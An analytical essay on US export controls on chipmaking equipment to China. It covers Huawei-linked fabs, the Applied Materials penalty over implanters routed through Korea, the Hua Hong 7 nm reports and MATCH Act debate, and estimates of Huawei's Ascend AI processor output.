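The satellite evidence is best for Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. According to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, Huawei is the main force behind three sites there. The newspaper relied on several people familiar with the matter, visits to the surrounding area and satellite images. The images, which heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* traces to the satellite company Planet Labs,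 show large buildings in April 2025 where construction had only begun in 2022. Huawei is said to run one site itself, for 7 nm phone and AI processors, and SiCarrier and SwaySure to run the other two.

An analyst can use such images to date the construction, measure the buildings and see how close together they are. The Financial Times also noticed that the three plants share a distinctive style. This suggests a common planner, but that could be Shenzhen's government rather than Huawei. The city reportedly supports these sites, and a government that pays for several plants could hire one architect for all of them. Both the claim that Huawei is in charge and the claim about 7 nm come from the newspaper's unnamed sources.

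Sinocities' *China's Chip Cities* reports that the Chinese corporate registry lists SiCarrier as wholly owned by Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a municipal investment company. TrendForce had called the state backing a rumour, but the registry confirms it. The US Entity List, however, gives "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as one of SiCarrier's other names. Both records could be accurate, since the city may hold all the shares of a company that began as a Huawei department and still works mainly for Huawei.

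The US government has published little of its own evidence. It may add a company to the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is acting against US interests or may do so. In December 2024 it added ten companies, including SiCarrier, SwaySure, Pensun and Si'En Qingdao, because it found that they posed a significant risk of contributing to Huawei's efforts. That finding does not establish who owns or runs their plants.

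SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that SiCarrier recently raised $2.8 billion, which is going into plants dedicated to Huawei and staffed by its employees. The firm's two estimates of equipment purchases are hard to reconcile. In 2024, Patel and colleagues put the network's spending on foreign equipment at $7.3 billion for that year, up 27% from the year before, which implies about $5.7 billion in 2023 and $13 billion over the two years. The later study says that Huawei has bought "over $9B" of tools. The two figures may cover different companies or periods, and both are estimates rather than totals from invoices.

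Sales rankings are better evidence that the plants are real and large. McGuire, citing a congressional investigation, says that SwaySure, Pensun and Si'En were among the top thirty customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. Companies that buy on this scale are equipping production lines, but the rankings don't show who will direct the lines or which process they will run.

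Huawei denies ties to the start-ups, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi*, while industry experts say it supports them with investment, staff and technology. The denial might be correct if "ties" means owning shares. Staff records, technology agreements and order books would be a better test, because together they would show who designs the process and who receives the wafers.

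Pengjin's case remains unresolved. Patel and colleagues wrote that it could import nearly all the Western equipment needed for 7 nm logic, but they did not show that it had ordered equipment unsuited to gallium nitride. Since December 2024, an order for advanced-node tools from a plant that claims to make simpler chips has been a red flag by itself, so toolmakers should now be checking for such orders. McGuire also says that new SMIC plants in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, publicly described as 28 nm projects, are moving well below 28 nm, but he doesn't describe the evidence.

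### Applied Materials and the implanters for SMIC

The best-documented case of restricted machines reaching SMIC involves Applied Materials' own assembly line for ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the company admits to 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022.

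Applied Materials had built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to China. In spring 2020 it began planning to finish some of them in South Korea, because it expected restrictions on customers such as SMIC. On 25 September 2020 it received an is-informed letter requiring a licence for this equipment. The next day a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. SMIC was added to the Entity List in December, and the first shipment from Korea left in March 2021, while Applied Materials' licence applications for direct shipments were still pending.

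Its trade-compliance staff had concluded that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines and made them foreign products. That test comes from customs law and is not in the export regulations. The Bureau found that production began in Massachusetts in response to SMIC's orders and that nearly all the parts came from there, so the machines remained American. The staff had also set up automatic blocks on shipments to SMIC, but overrode them manually whenever a machine passed their checklist.

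The order against Applied Materials covers 54 completed shipments, worth $118.5 million, and two attempted ones worth $3.9 million each. The penalty was $252.5 million, twice the total value. The Bureau of Industry and Security says this is the most the law allows. Applied Materials must also audit its sales of chipmaking equipment to China for 2026 and 2027. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work at the company.

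Investigators could prove all this because the seller was an American company whose emails, shipping labels and order records they could obtain. The enforcement order establishes who ordered the machines and why, quoting SMIC's management urging Applied Materials to hurry because implanters were "the bottle neck" for expanding one of SMIC's Beijing plants. It does not allege that SMIC used the machines for 7 nm chips or moved them between plants, and the violations didn't depend on either. Even with this evidence, the enforcement order came more than three years after the last attempted shipment.

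According to the same records, SMIC bought about $1.4 billion of tools between 2016 and 2020 from Applied Materials, which it called its most important partner in the industry. SMIC's total purchases were therefore probably far below McCaul's $40 billion in approved licences.

### What service engineers can see

The toolmakers' on-site staff handle spare parts, adjustments and upgrades throughout a machine's life. In ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, a 2023 interview, Dylan Patel explained how a service engineer might rule out a 14 nm process from a routine request, without seeing the finished chip. If a plant asks for help laying down copper lines at 36 nm, it can't be running a 14 nm process, because no 14 nm process has lines that fine.

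In the same interview, Doug O'Laughlin, another industry analyst, was less sure that the knowledge reaches head office. Making a chip takes thousands of steps, and an engineer may see only one. Local Chinese staff may do most of the servicing and simply answer whoever calls. So a toolmaker could have the relevant facts spread across many service tickets without anyone putting them together.

US law gives toolmakers some reason to make the connection. Many licence requirements depend on what the seller knows, and the December 2024 red flags include several that a service department would notice, such as a request to maintain a machine that a third party has altered for more advanced work, a new customer whose senior engineers overlap with those of a listed company, or a new customer that wants a product designed for a former customer now on the list. The seller must resolve such a warning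 before it proceeds. This is generally a duty to investigate and, if necessary, stop, not a duty to report. The RFF exception does require its users to report, and Applied Materials must now report possible violations that its audits find.

American engineers are also missing from the plants where they would learn most. McGuire says US limits on services led American firms to stop on-site and remote maintenance at advanced plants in China. Dutch and Japanese companies kept staff there, including at SMIC and Huawei plants. He wants those staff withdrawn, since China probably couldn't keep its immersion lithography machines running without ASML's help.

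Stopping service would hurt production, but it would also remove the last foreigners who can see what the plants are doing. Governments could instead make continued service conditional on reports about what the machines are doing. Customers would then have a strong reason to tell engineers less, and the reports would be of little use unless someone checked them against spare-parts orders and machine logs. Stopping service looks like the better choice for a plant already known to make advanced chips, because there is less left to find out. If a plant's process is in dispute, keeping the engineers there may be more useful.

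### Are plants in one country interchangeable?

Patel and colleagues conclude that officials should treat China's chip plants as interchangeable and assume that nobody can control a machine's use once it is in the country. McCaul gave a legal reason for the same view, arguing that Chinese law lets the government compel a company to hand over equipment and that restrictions on due diligence leave American officials and sellers almost no way to find out if this happens. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), by the House Select Committee on the CCP, recommended that equipment controls cover all of China instead of individual companies. The committee did not claim that any toolmaker had broken the law.

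There is good evidence that the declared buyer of a machine may not be its real user. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed two SMIC-related research organisations that had acquired, or tried to acquire, American tools or components that might support advanced production at listed plants. In September 2025 the bureau listed two more Chinese companies for acquiring equipment for SMIC's Beijing plants, as The Express Tribune reported.

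There is much less evidence that companies move machines after installation, and none of these cases describes it. A large machine has to be dismantled, reinstalled and recalibrated, usually with the maker's help, so a move would be expensive and the toolmaker would have a fair chance of noticing. Wafers are far easier to move, which is why the bridge in Shanghai matters more than the fact that plants in Shenzhen share a street.

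A company with several plants can also benefit without moving anything. If a new plant takes over its orders for older chips, its advanced plant can use more machine time for advanced ones. An inspector at the new plant would find exactly what the company had declared. I think this is the strongest argument for treating a group's plants together, and it holds even if the company meets every licence condition.

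McGuire's remedy is to ban sales to China of any machine that can process 300 mm wafers. Customs officers can check a machine's wafer size much more easily than they can check its future use, and no advanced plant uses smaller wafers. But most plants making chips at 90 nm or below also use 300 mm wafers. McGuire regards that as an advantage, because he also wants to slow China's growth in older chips. For someone who wants only to stop advanced production, the ban offers certainty but also blocks many sales to plants making older chips. Patel and colleagues add that if the United States acts alone, foreign competitors may take over the sales wherever they have a comparable machine.

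A ban on new sales also does not affect machines already delivered. According to McGuire, China bought 90 immersion lithography machines from ASML in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. These machines need parts and service for years, and a supplier provides both to a specific machine at a specific address. Some control is therefore possible after delivery, but it has to be applied plant by plant.

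Past experience also gives some support to plant-level control. Fujian Jinhua nearly went out of business after the United States listed it in 2018, which would be surprising if it could easily have borrowed another plant's machines. SMIC South did much better under its restrictions, but McGuire attributes this largely to allied companies continuing to supply and service it. They could do so because their countries had not applied the same list, and this would have been true even if no wafer or machine ever left the plant it was meant for. A plant that can still buy older equipment also risks losing that access if it makes advanced chips, whereas a plant under a complete ban has no such reason to hold back.

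For this to work, officials would have to count linked plants as one, examine neighbouring plants that share managers or customers, and get allies to do the same. They would also need access. McCaul asked for checks at every SMIC plant and an audit of the company's books, with a pause on all existing SMIC licences if China refused. SMIC would then have to show that its plants were separate to keep buying for any of them.

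## Hua Hong and Huawei: acting on reports that a plant makes 7-nanometre chips

In 2026 the Commerce Department restricted shipments to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, although nobody had publicly shown a 7 nm chip from either plant. In SMIC's case, laboratories had examined the company's 7 nm chips before officials began arguing about which of its buildings made them.

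### From a news story to a set of letters

Huali Microelectronics is Hua Hong Group's contract chipmaking business, and its most advanced plant is Hua Hong Fab 6 in Shanghai. On 16 March 2026, Reuters reported that Huali was preparing a 7 nm process in Shanghai and that Huawei was working with the company (published in Dawn as *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, 2026). Huali planned capacity for a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of the year, with more to be added later. Research had begun at Fab 6 in 2025 with support from Chinese toolmakers, including Huawei-backed SiCarrier.

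The company's website listed 28 and 22 nm processes for Fab 6. That doesn't contradict the Reuters story, because a foundry advertises the processes that customers can order, which would not normally include one still in development. Even if the list was accurate in March, the plant could be using an unlisted process by December.

Company announcements were slightly more useful because they showed that Huali planned to spend heavily on its processes, though not on which ones. In December 2025 Huali's sister company, Hua Hong Semiconductor, said it planned to buy a controlling stake in Huali and raise 7.56 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) for research and better technology there. *Hua Hong übernimmt HLMC* (Dobler, 2026) put the cost of the takeover at just over €1 billion.

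In late April, about five weeks after the first Reuters story, the Commerce Department sent is-informed letters to at least a handful of suppliers, according to a second Reuters report carried by The Standard in Hong Kong. The letters told them to halt certain shipments of tools and other materials to two Hua Hong plants. The three big American toolmakers, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, were believed to be among the recipients.

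One of the two plants was Fab 6. The other, Fab 8a, does not appear on the company's website, and Reuters' sources said it was believed to be under construction, so officials must have acted on what they expected it to make. US export regulations allow this by letting the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence by individual notice if it sees an "unacceptable risk" that goods will go into advanced chip production. The Bureau doesn't have to show that production has started or publish its reasons.

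A letter therefore works well for a single plant, because officials can apply it to one that the company has never announced. But it binds only the companies that receive it. McGuire told Reuters that the letters were an overdue first step and would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Applied Materials, for example, had earlier sent implanters to SMIC from South Korea. Hua Hong might also replace the missing American tools with tools from China or other countries.

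The Commerce Department can also turn the restrictions in a letter into a rule that covers other companies. It did this after sending letters in 2022 to the same three toolmakers about advanced Chinese plants. Under the Trump administration, the department has used letters fairly often but has not always turned them into rules.

### How strong is the evidence?

None of Reuters' sources for the March story agreed to be named, and the number of people behind each claim varied:

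| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| Huali is preparing a 7 nm process at its Shanghai plant | Four |
| Huawei is collaborating on it | Three |
| Huali plans capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 | Two |
| Research began at Fab 6 in 2025, with SiCarrier's support | One |
| Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips, is using the line for a tape-out | One |

A tape-out is the step at which a designer commits a finished design to a physical prototype. The claims about how far the work had progressed therefore come from the fewest people. Readers also cannot tell whether the four main sources are independent. They could work for four different companies or have heard the same thing at one meeting.

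Reuters could not determine how Hua Hong had achieved the process, how efficiently it could make chips with it, or which major equipment suppliers had taken part. Hua Hong Group, Huali, Hua Hong Semiconductor, Huawei, SiCarrier and Biren did not respond to questions, and ASML said it does not comment on deliveries. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because if the story was true, confirming it would have put Huali's supply of foreign machines at risk.

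Some later reports fit the March story. SMIC's reported licensing of its 7 nm-class processes to Hua Hong would explain how Huali could reach 7 nm so quickly. Other sources told Reuters in April that Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. The letters are harder to weigh, because officials may partly have been reacting to the March story. But that story did not mention Fab 8a, so the officials probably had some information of their own.

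As of early December 2026, no laboratory appears to have published a teardown of a 7 nm chip made by Huali, so there is still no public physical evidence that it makes them. In July, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) covered a teardown, but of a chip made by SMIC.

The evidence makes it likely that Huali was developing a 7 nm process in 2026. There is much less evidence about whether Huali has used that process to make chips for sale.

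### Research, trial wafers and volume production

A plant said to be "working on 7 nm" could be at any of several quite different stages, and an outsider would look for different signs of each.

| Stage | What the plant does | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Develops individual steps, then the whole sequence, using test patterns | Orders for one or two of each new tool, specialist hiring, no customers' chips |
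| Trial wafers | Runs customers' designs in small batches to find faults and raise yield | Orders for full sets of masks, prototypes in a customer's laboratory |
| Volume production | Runs the same designs week after week | Tools bought in matched sets, steady purchases of materials and parts, products with packaging dates spread over many months |

Biren's reported tape-out would put Huali at the start of the trial stage in March. One working prototype would prove that the process can make a chip, but to show volume production, an investigator would need chips from many batches, or purchasing records that only a plant in steady use would generate.

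Deliveries of lithography machines would reveal little about the early stages of 7 nm production, because a plant that already makes 28 nm chips has immersion machines and could reassign a couple of them. If a 7 nm wafer passes through an immersion machine 50 times, and each machine handles 200 passes an hour for 500 hours a month, one machine could support 2,000 wafers a month and two would be enough for 3,000. Deliveries of the most precise etching, deposition and measuring tools would be more revealing, because a 28 nm line has less use for them.

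The planned capacity is also a poor guide to the number of working chips. With 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, 3,000 wafers a month would yield about 81,000 large AI processors of 6 cm² each. With 0.5, which is plausible for a new process, they would yield about 13,000. Reuters' sources gave a wafer target but no yield.

US law also treats these stages differently. The general restriction on advanced plants applies only to "production" of advanced-node chips, and the regulations class pilot production as "development". A seller could therefore argue that a plant running only trial wafers is not yet covered. Companies that receive a letter can no longer make that argument.

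### The MATCH Act: judging a plant by its owner

On 13 April 2026, shortly before the letters went out, two senators from each party introduced a broader measure, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). It combines controls on countries with controls on individual companies.

The countrywide controls would apply to chipmaking equipment that Chinese companies cannot yet replace. Officials would refuse licences to send it anywhere in China, except to existing plants that foreign companies own and operate. A machine would qualify if no "country of concern" makes enough comparable machines to supply 75% of those countries' demand. The bill would automatically cover some equipment, including all immersion lithography machines.

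The company controls would apply to "covered facilities" and reach much further down the supply chain, to any item that US law covers or could cover. Covered facilities would include every Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced-node chips, every plant belonging to a Chinese toolmaker, and every plant belonging to Hua Hong Semiconductor, Huawei, SMIC, CXMT or the flash-memory maker YMTC, whatever the plant makes.

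The bill also covers these companies' affiliates and any entity that has a joint venture, joint development agreement or technology collaboration with them. When the senators introduced it, Huali was a sister company of Hua Hong Semiconductor, so the bill covered Fab 6 through its wording on common ownership. Read literally, the wording on partners would also cover a European company's own plants if that company had a joint development agreement with Hua Hong. The proposed rules for direct American exports apply only to plants in countries of concern, but the extended controls on allies' exports have no such limit.

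The Senate bill would make most of the evidence about Fab 6's process legally unnecessary, because it largely relies on a presumption about the plant's owner rather than proof about the plant. Officials would need to establish who owns the plant or works with it, which is usually easier than finding out what is on its wafers.

The same scheme covers servicing, which the bill defines to include repair, calibration, software updates, training and advice, whether in person or remote. This would matter at Fab 6 if Huali is using machines it already has, because a ban on new sales would leave those machines running.

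Allies would have 150 days from the law's enactment to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of 90 days. If a country that makes chipmaking equipment had not done so, and diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would extend US controls to that country's exports. Normally, American parts bring a foreign machine under US law only if they exceed a set share of its value. The bill would reduce that share to zero. It would also let officials restrict how foreign toolmakers use essential American components. ASML is exposed to such restrictions because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in California for ASML's lithography machines.

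The bill first introduced in the House also named Hua Hong among the companies of concern. A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Michael Baumgartner offered in June, left the company out.

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong's plants | All covered | Covered only if they make advanced-node chips |
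| SMIC, CXMT and YMTC | All plants covered | Covered if already under certain US restrictions |
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Under the June text, officials would again have to decide whether Fab 6 makes advanced-node chips. The amendment required them to work out how to make such decisions and to give Congress the analysis behind each finding. It also gave industry a confidential way to send them information.

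By 15 July the MATCH Act was expected to go into the Senate's annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that the text included the MATCH Act, which was not yet law, and that the House could vote within days. McGuire told them that this version was softer than the original but would still require a ban on using US technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can currently buy.

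### The argument over the Act

Supporters of acting on reports can point to the timetable at Fab 6. If Huali kept to its plan, it would go from research to a few thousand wafers a month in less than two years. Laboratories took a year to identify SMIC's mining chip. If they took as long with a Huali chip, a regulator who waited for them might not act until late 2027. By then the plant could have bought most of the machines it needed.

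A rule based on ownership would also be harder to evade. Hua Hong was apparently building Fab 8a before the plant appeared on its website, but the Senate bill would cover a new building from the day a listed company owned it. Toolmakers would no longer have to judge whether a customer's 28 nm label was accurate, and Hua Hong would gain nothing by using a misleading one.

The Dutch government objects mainly to who would make the decision. In November it called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). He then cut short a trip to Qatar to lobby in Washington. "The Netherlands decides its own export control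 policy," he said (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also argued that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

Supporters can reply that the bill starts with diplomacy and lets the Commerce Department lift the extended controls once an ally has adopted equivalent ones. They can add that American restrictions alone did not stop Dutch and Japanese companies from servicing SMIC's most advanced plant. This is a good argument for coordination, but it only partly answers the Dutch complaint, because a government can choose how to restrict its companies but triggers US controls if it does not do so within 150 days. A dispute like this may also make it harder for American investigators to get voluntary help with ASML's delivery and service records for its machines in China.

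The toolmakers stand to lose a lot of money. Shares in Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials fell by between 3.1% and 5.8% in one day in April, and one of Reuters' sources said that suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales from the letters alone. Chinese customers have accounted for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% in anticipation of the Act, a serious loss but smaller than the complete loss of business in China that Sjoerdsma has warned of. The letters bind only American companies, which might prefer a rule that also binds their foreign competitors, since a Japanese or Dutch rival could not then take over the lost orders.

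How much the Act would slow Hua Hong is less certain. Chinese plants have their own engineers, and toolmakers' local staff could move to Chinese service companies. The plants could also stockpile parts before the controls on allied exports took effect, which could take 240 days under the Senate bill and 300 under the June amendment, including extensions. Both texts acknowledge the danger of stockpiling.

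The effect of the controls differs from machine to machine. The countrywide controls focus on equipment that Chinese companies cannot replace, and immersion lithography machines are very hard to keep running without ASML. The company controls also apply to tools that Chinese suppliers already make well. For those tools, the foreign toolmaker would lose a sale to a Chinese competitor, and the plant might lose very little.

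Hua Hong has seven plants, and the reports of 7 nm work concern Fab 6 and perhaps the unfinished Fab 8a. Fab 5 makes older chips, at 40 to 55 nm, but the Senate bill would treat it the same as Fab 6 and gives Hua Hong no procedure for showing that a plant makes only older chips. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who expects broad support for further limits on chip exports to China, also called the proposal too broad and said it needed amending.

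Supporters of the presumption could answer that a group can move older work between plants to free its best machines, which is also the argument for treating all of SMIC's plants together. This is somewhat persuasive if the plants run similar processes, but less so for Fab 5, which would need new equipment and a new process before it could take over Fab 6's 28 and 22 nm orders. The presumption is therefore easier to justify for Fab 6 and Fab 8a than for the rest of the group.

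Congress could make the presumption rebuttable and keep most of its speed. Every Hua Hong plant would start out restricted, but a plant that opened its production records and machines to inspectors could regain access to equipment for older chips. The June amendment instead requires officials to justify restrictions on each Hua Hong plant, which protects Fab 5 but again delays restrictions on Fab 6.

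## Counting the AI chips that Huawei and its manufacturers produce

Few people still dispute that SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei on a 7 nm-class process, but the number it makes is much less certain. Huawei and SMIC don't publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it. For 2025, published estimates for Huawei's Ascend AI processors range from at most 200,000 to about 805,000. US officials cite such figures when lawmakers ask whether export controls are working.

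### From wafers to processors

The usual calculation starts at the foundry:

processors = wafers started × share used for AI chips × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per processor

The result is an upper limit because each processor also needs memory and time on a packaging line, and whichever runs out first limits actual output.

The number of dies on a wafer is a matter of geometry. A common approximation is

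π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S),

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI processor in 2025, contains two dies of about 665 mm² each. For a 300 mm wafer the formula gives 106 − 26, or about 80 dies.

A thousand wafers therefore hold about 80,000 of these dies. At a yield of 30%, 24,000 of them work, enough for 12,000 processors. At 60%, 48,000 work, enough for 24,000 processors. If an analyst's yield estimate is off by a factor of two, so is the output estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* reports a yield of only about 20% for the AI chips that SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer. That figure depends on what counts as a failure, because some rejected dies only miss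 a speed or voltage target and could go into a cheaper product.

Die size matters almost as much. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports that the next processor, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 mm² each. A wafer holds about 143 such dies. The defect rate that gives a 30% yield at 665 mm² gives about 48% at 400 mm², so a thousand wafers would supply nearly 35,000 processors instead of 12,000. This assumes the same defect rate for both chips, but the 950 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process, which may have more defects. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also argues that smaller dies combined with advanced packaging could give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes.

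SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Phone processors compete for the same wafers, so the share that goes to AI chips is a business decision that can change within months. At 30% yield, 5,000 wafers a month would be enough for 720,000 910Cs a year. At the same yield, 20,000 wafers a month would supply just under six million working dies a year. Those wafers hold only 1.6 million dies a month before SMIC rejects any, so SemiAnalysis cannot be right that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions" of Ascend dies a month.

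The calculation also has to allow for production time. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At that rate, a processor finished in December 2026 would have started as a wafer in April. If SMIC is expanding, multiplying its year-end monthly capacity by twelve will overstate what it delivered that year.

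### Memory as the limit

SemiAnalysis concluded in 2025 that memory limited Huawei's AI chip production more than SMIC's wafer supply did. A 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese companies had obtained about 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million processors. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of those stacks directly. About seven million stacks arrived in the month between when the US announced memory controls in December 2024 and when it began enforcing them.

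Epoch AI worked out how much of this stock Huawei had left for 2026:

1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Those processors contain about 6.1 million stacks.
3. One package in five failed, so Huawei actually used about 7.6 million stacks.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks, with the same failure rate, would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

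The answer depends heavily on the first assumption. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, it had enough left for only about 150,000 processors. The 2026 estimate also depends on the 2025 estimate. If Huawei made fewer processors in 2025 than Epoch AI estimates, it had more memory left over, and the 2026 estimate should be higher.

Chinese memory is the next source. Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished processor. If CXMT ran 5,000 wafers a month through late 2025 and then increased steadily, it would start about 210,000 memory wafers during 2026. But processors finished that year could use only the roughly 110,000 wafers started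 between August 2025 and July 2026.

Smuggled memory is the least certain source. Epoch AI estimated it from the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products that analysts accuse of supplying restricted memory to China. It treated revenue above the normal level as smuggling, assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte and assigned 80% of the memory to Huawei. For 2026, this gave enough memory for 80,000 processors with 96 gigabytes each, which corresponds to about $144 million of extra revenue before packaging losses. At $30 per gigabyte, the same revenue would correspond to enough memory for 40,000 processors. Ordinary orders can also raise a distributor's revenue, and Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative.

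Huawei can also avoid high-bandwidth memory. One version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, probably uses slower, more plentiful memory similar to the kind in phones. Epoch AI infers this partly from a purported photograph, in which the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be high-bandwidth memory. The slower memory suits the first stage of answering a query, when the processor reads the whole prompt at once and does a lot of computation for each byte it moves.

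### The published estimates

The lowest figure for 2025 came from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls. He told a congressional hearing on 12 June that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quoted him as saying that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000".

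Huawei's plans for 2026 became public through a Bloomberg report that cited people familiar with them. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* gives a target of about 600,000 910Cs, roughly twice the output expected for 2025. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives a target of up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. Feith (2026), in testimony published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites an estimate for the same year from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The estimate states Huawei's output as an equivalent number of Nvidia B300s, a far more powerful processor.

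| Source | Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | At most 200,000 | "Production capacity" |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2025 | About 300,000 (implied) | 910C processors only |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 | All Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | All Ascends |
| SemiAnalysis | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that Chinese memory could support |
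| Bloomberg's sources | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies, including stock |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | All Ascends |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 62,000–160,000 | Equivalent number of B300s |

The gap between Kessler's and SemiAnalysis's figures may partly reflect what each was counting. Kessler may have meant only what Chinese plants could make, while SemiAnalysis included processors with dies that TSMC had made. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million of those dies, and the 805,000 processors needed only about 1.5 million, so Huawei could in principle have built them all without any dies from SMIC.

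Even then, the two disagree about SMIC. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. At 30% yield, that takes about 8,700 wafers a month. Kessler's figure, if he meant 910Cs, takes about 1,400. The difference has to come from the number of wafers SMIC gave Huawei, the yield, or both. SemiAnalysis isn't entirely consistent either, since it says elsewhere in the same study that Huawei would have made 1.175 million processors in 2025 if it had had enough memory.

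Bloomberg's sources and SemiAnalysis differ by a factor of two on the 910C in 2025, and the published inputs don't explain why. The two figures for 2026, 1.6 million and 1.5 million, differ by nearly as much because the first counts dies and the second counts processors, which need two dies each. Bloomberg's figure also includes dies already in stock and relies on Huawei's internal estimates of yield, so it isn't a forecast of what SMIC will make that year.

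Epoch AI expects Chinese high-bandwidth memory to support about 240,000 processors in 2026, which is close to SemiAnalysis's range, although the two assume different processor models. The rest of Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million processors consists of 750,000 units of the 950PR without high-bandwidth memory, 430,000 units of the 910C using foreign memory already in China, and 80,000 processors using newly smuggled memory. In 2025 SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei put the 950PR into mass production in early 2026 anyway, so the main assumption behind SemiAnalysis's lower forecast was wrong.

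The Institute for Progress estimate looks tiny because it is in B300 equivalents. Epoch AI calculates that a B300 has 6.75 times the peak computing speed of an Ascend 950. If the institute used a similar ratio, its range corresponds to roughly 420,000 to 1.1 million 950s. Epoch AI's mix contains 1.07 million 950s, near the top of that range.

Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. Epoch AI notes that its estimate of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship, but half of Epoch AI's estimate, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from another report of Huawei's plans. The close match between Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis for 2025 is weaker evidence than two independent counts would be, because both start from 13 million foreign memory stacks.

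Huawei's expected revenue is another way to check the figure of 1.5 million processors. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which would be $8,000 per processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 of the 950DT, the version with high-bandwidth memory, and assumes a price of about $20,000 each. Those would bring in $6.4 billion, so the other 1.18 million processors would have to sell for an average of about $4,700, which seems low. This is some reason to think that 1.5 million is too high, although Huawei may use many processors in its own data centres or sell the 950DT for less.

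Nobody has published an audited count for either year. A teardown found Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the 910C alongside the TSMC dies, which supports the claim that Huawei's 2025 output depended on foreign stock but does not support any particular count. The figure of 200,000 finished processors in 2025 looks too low, since even the more cautious account from Bloomberg's sources implies 300,000 of one model. The uncertainty matters less for comparisons with Nvidia, because Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 computing output at under 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the extremes of its estimates.

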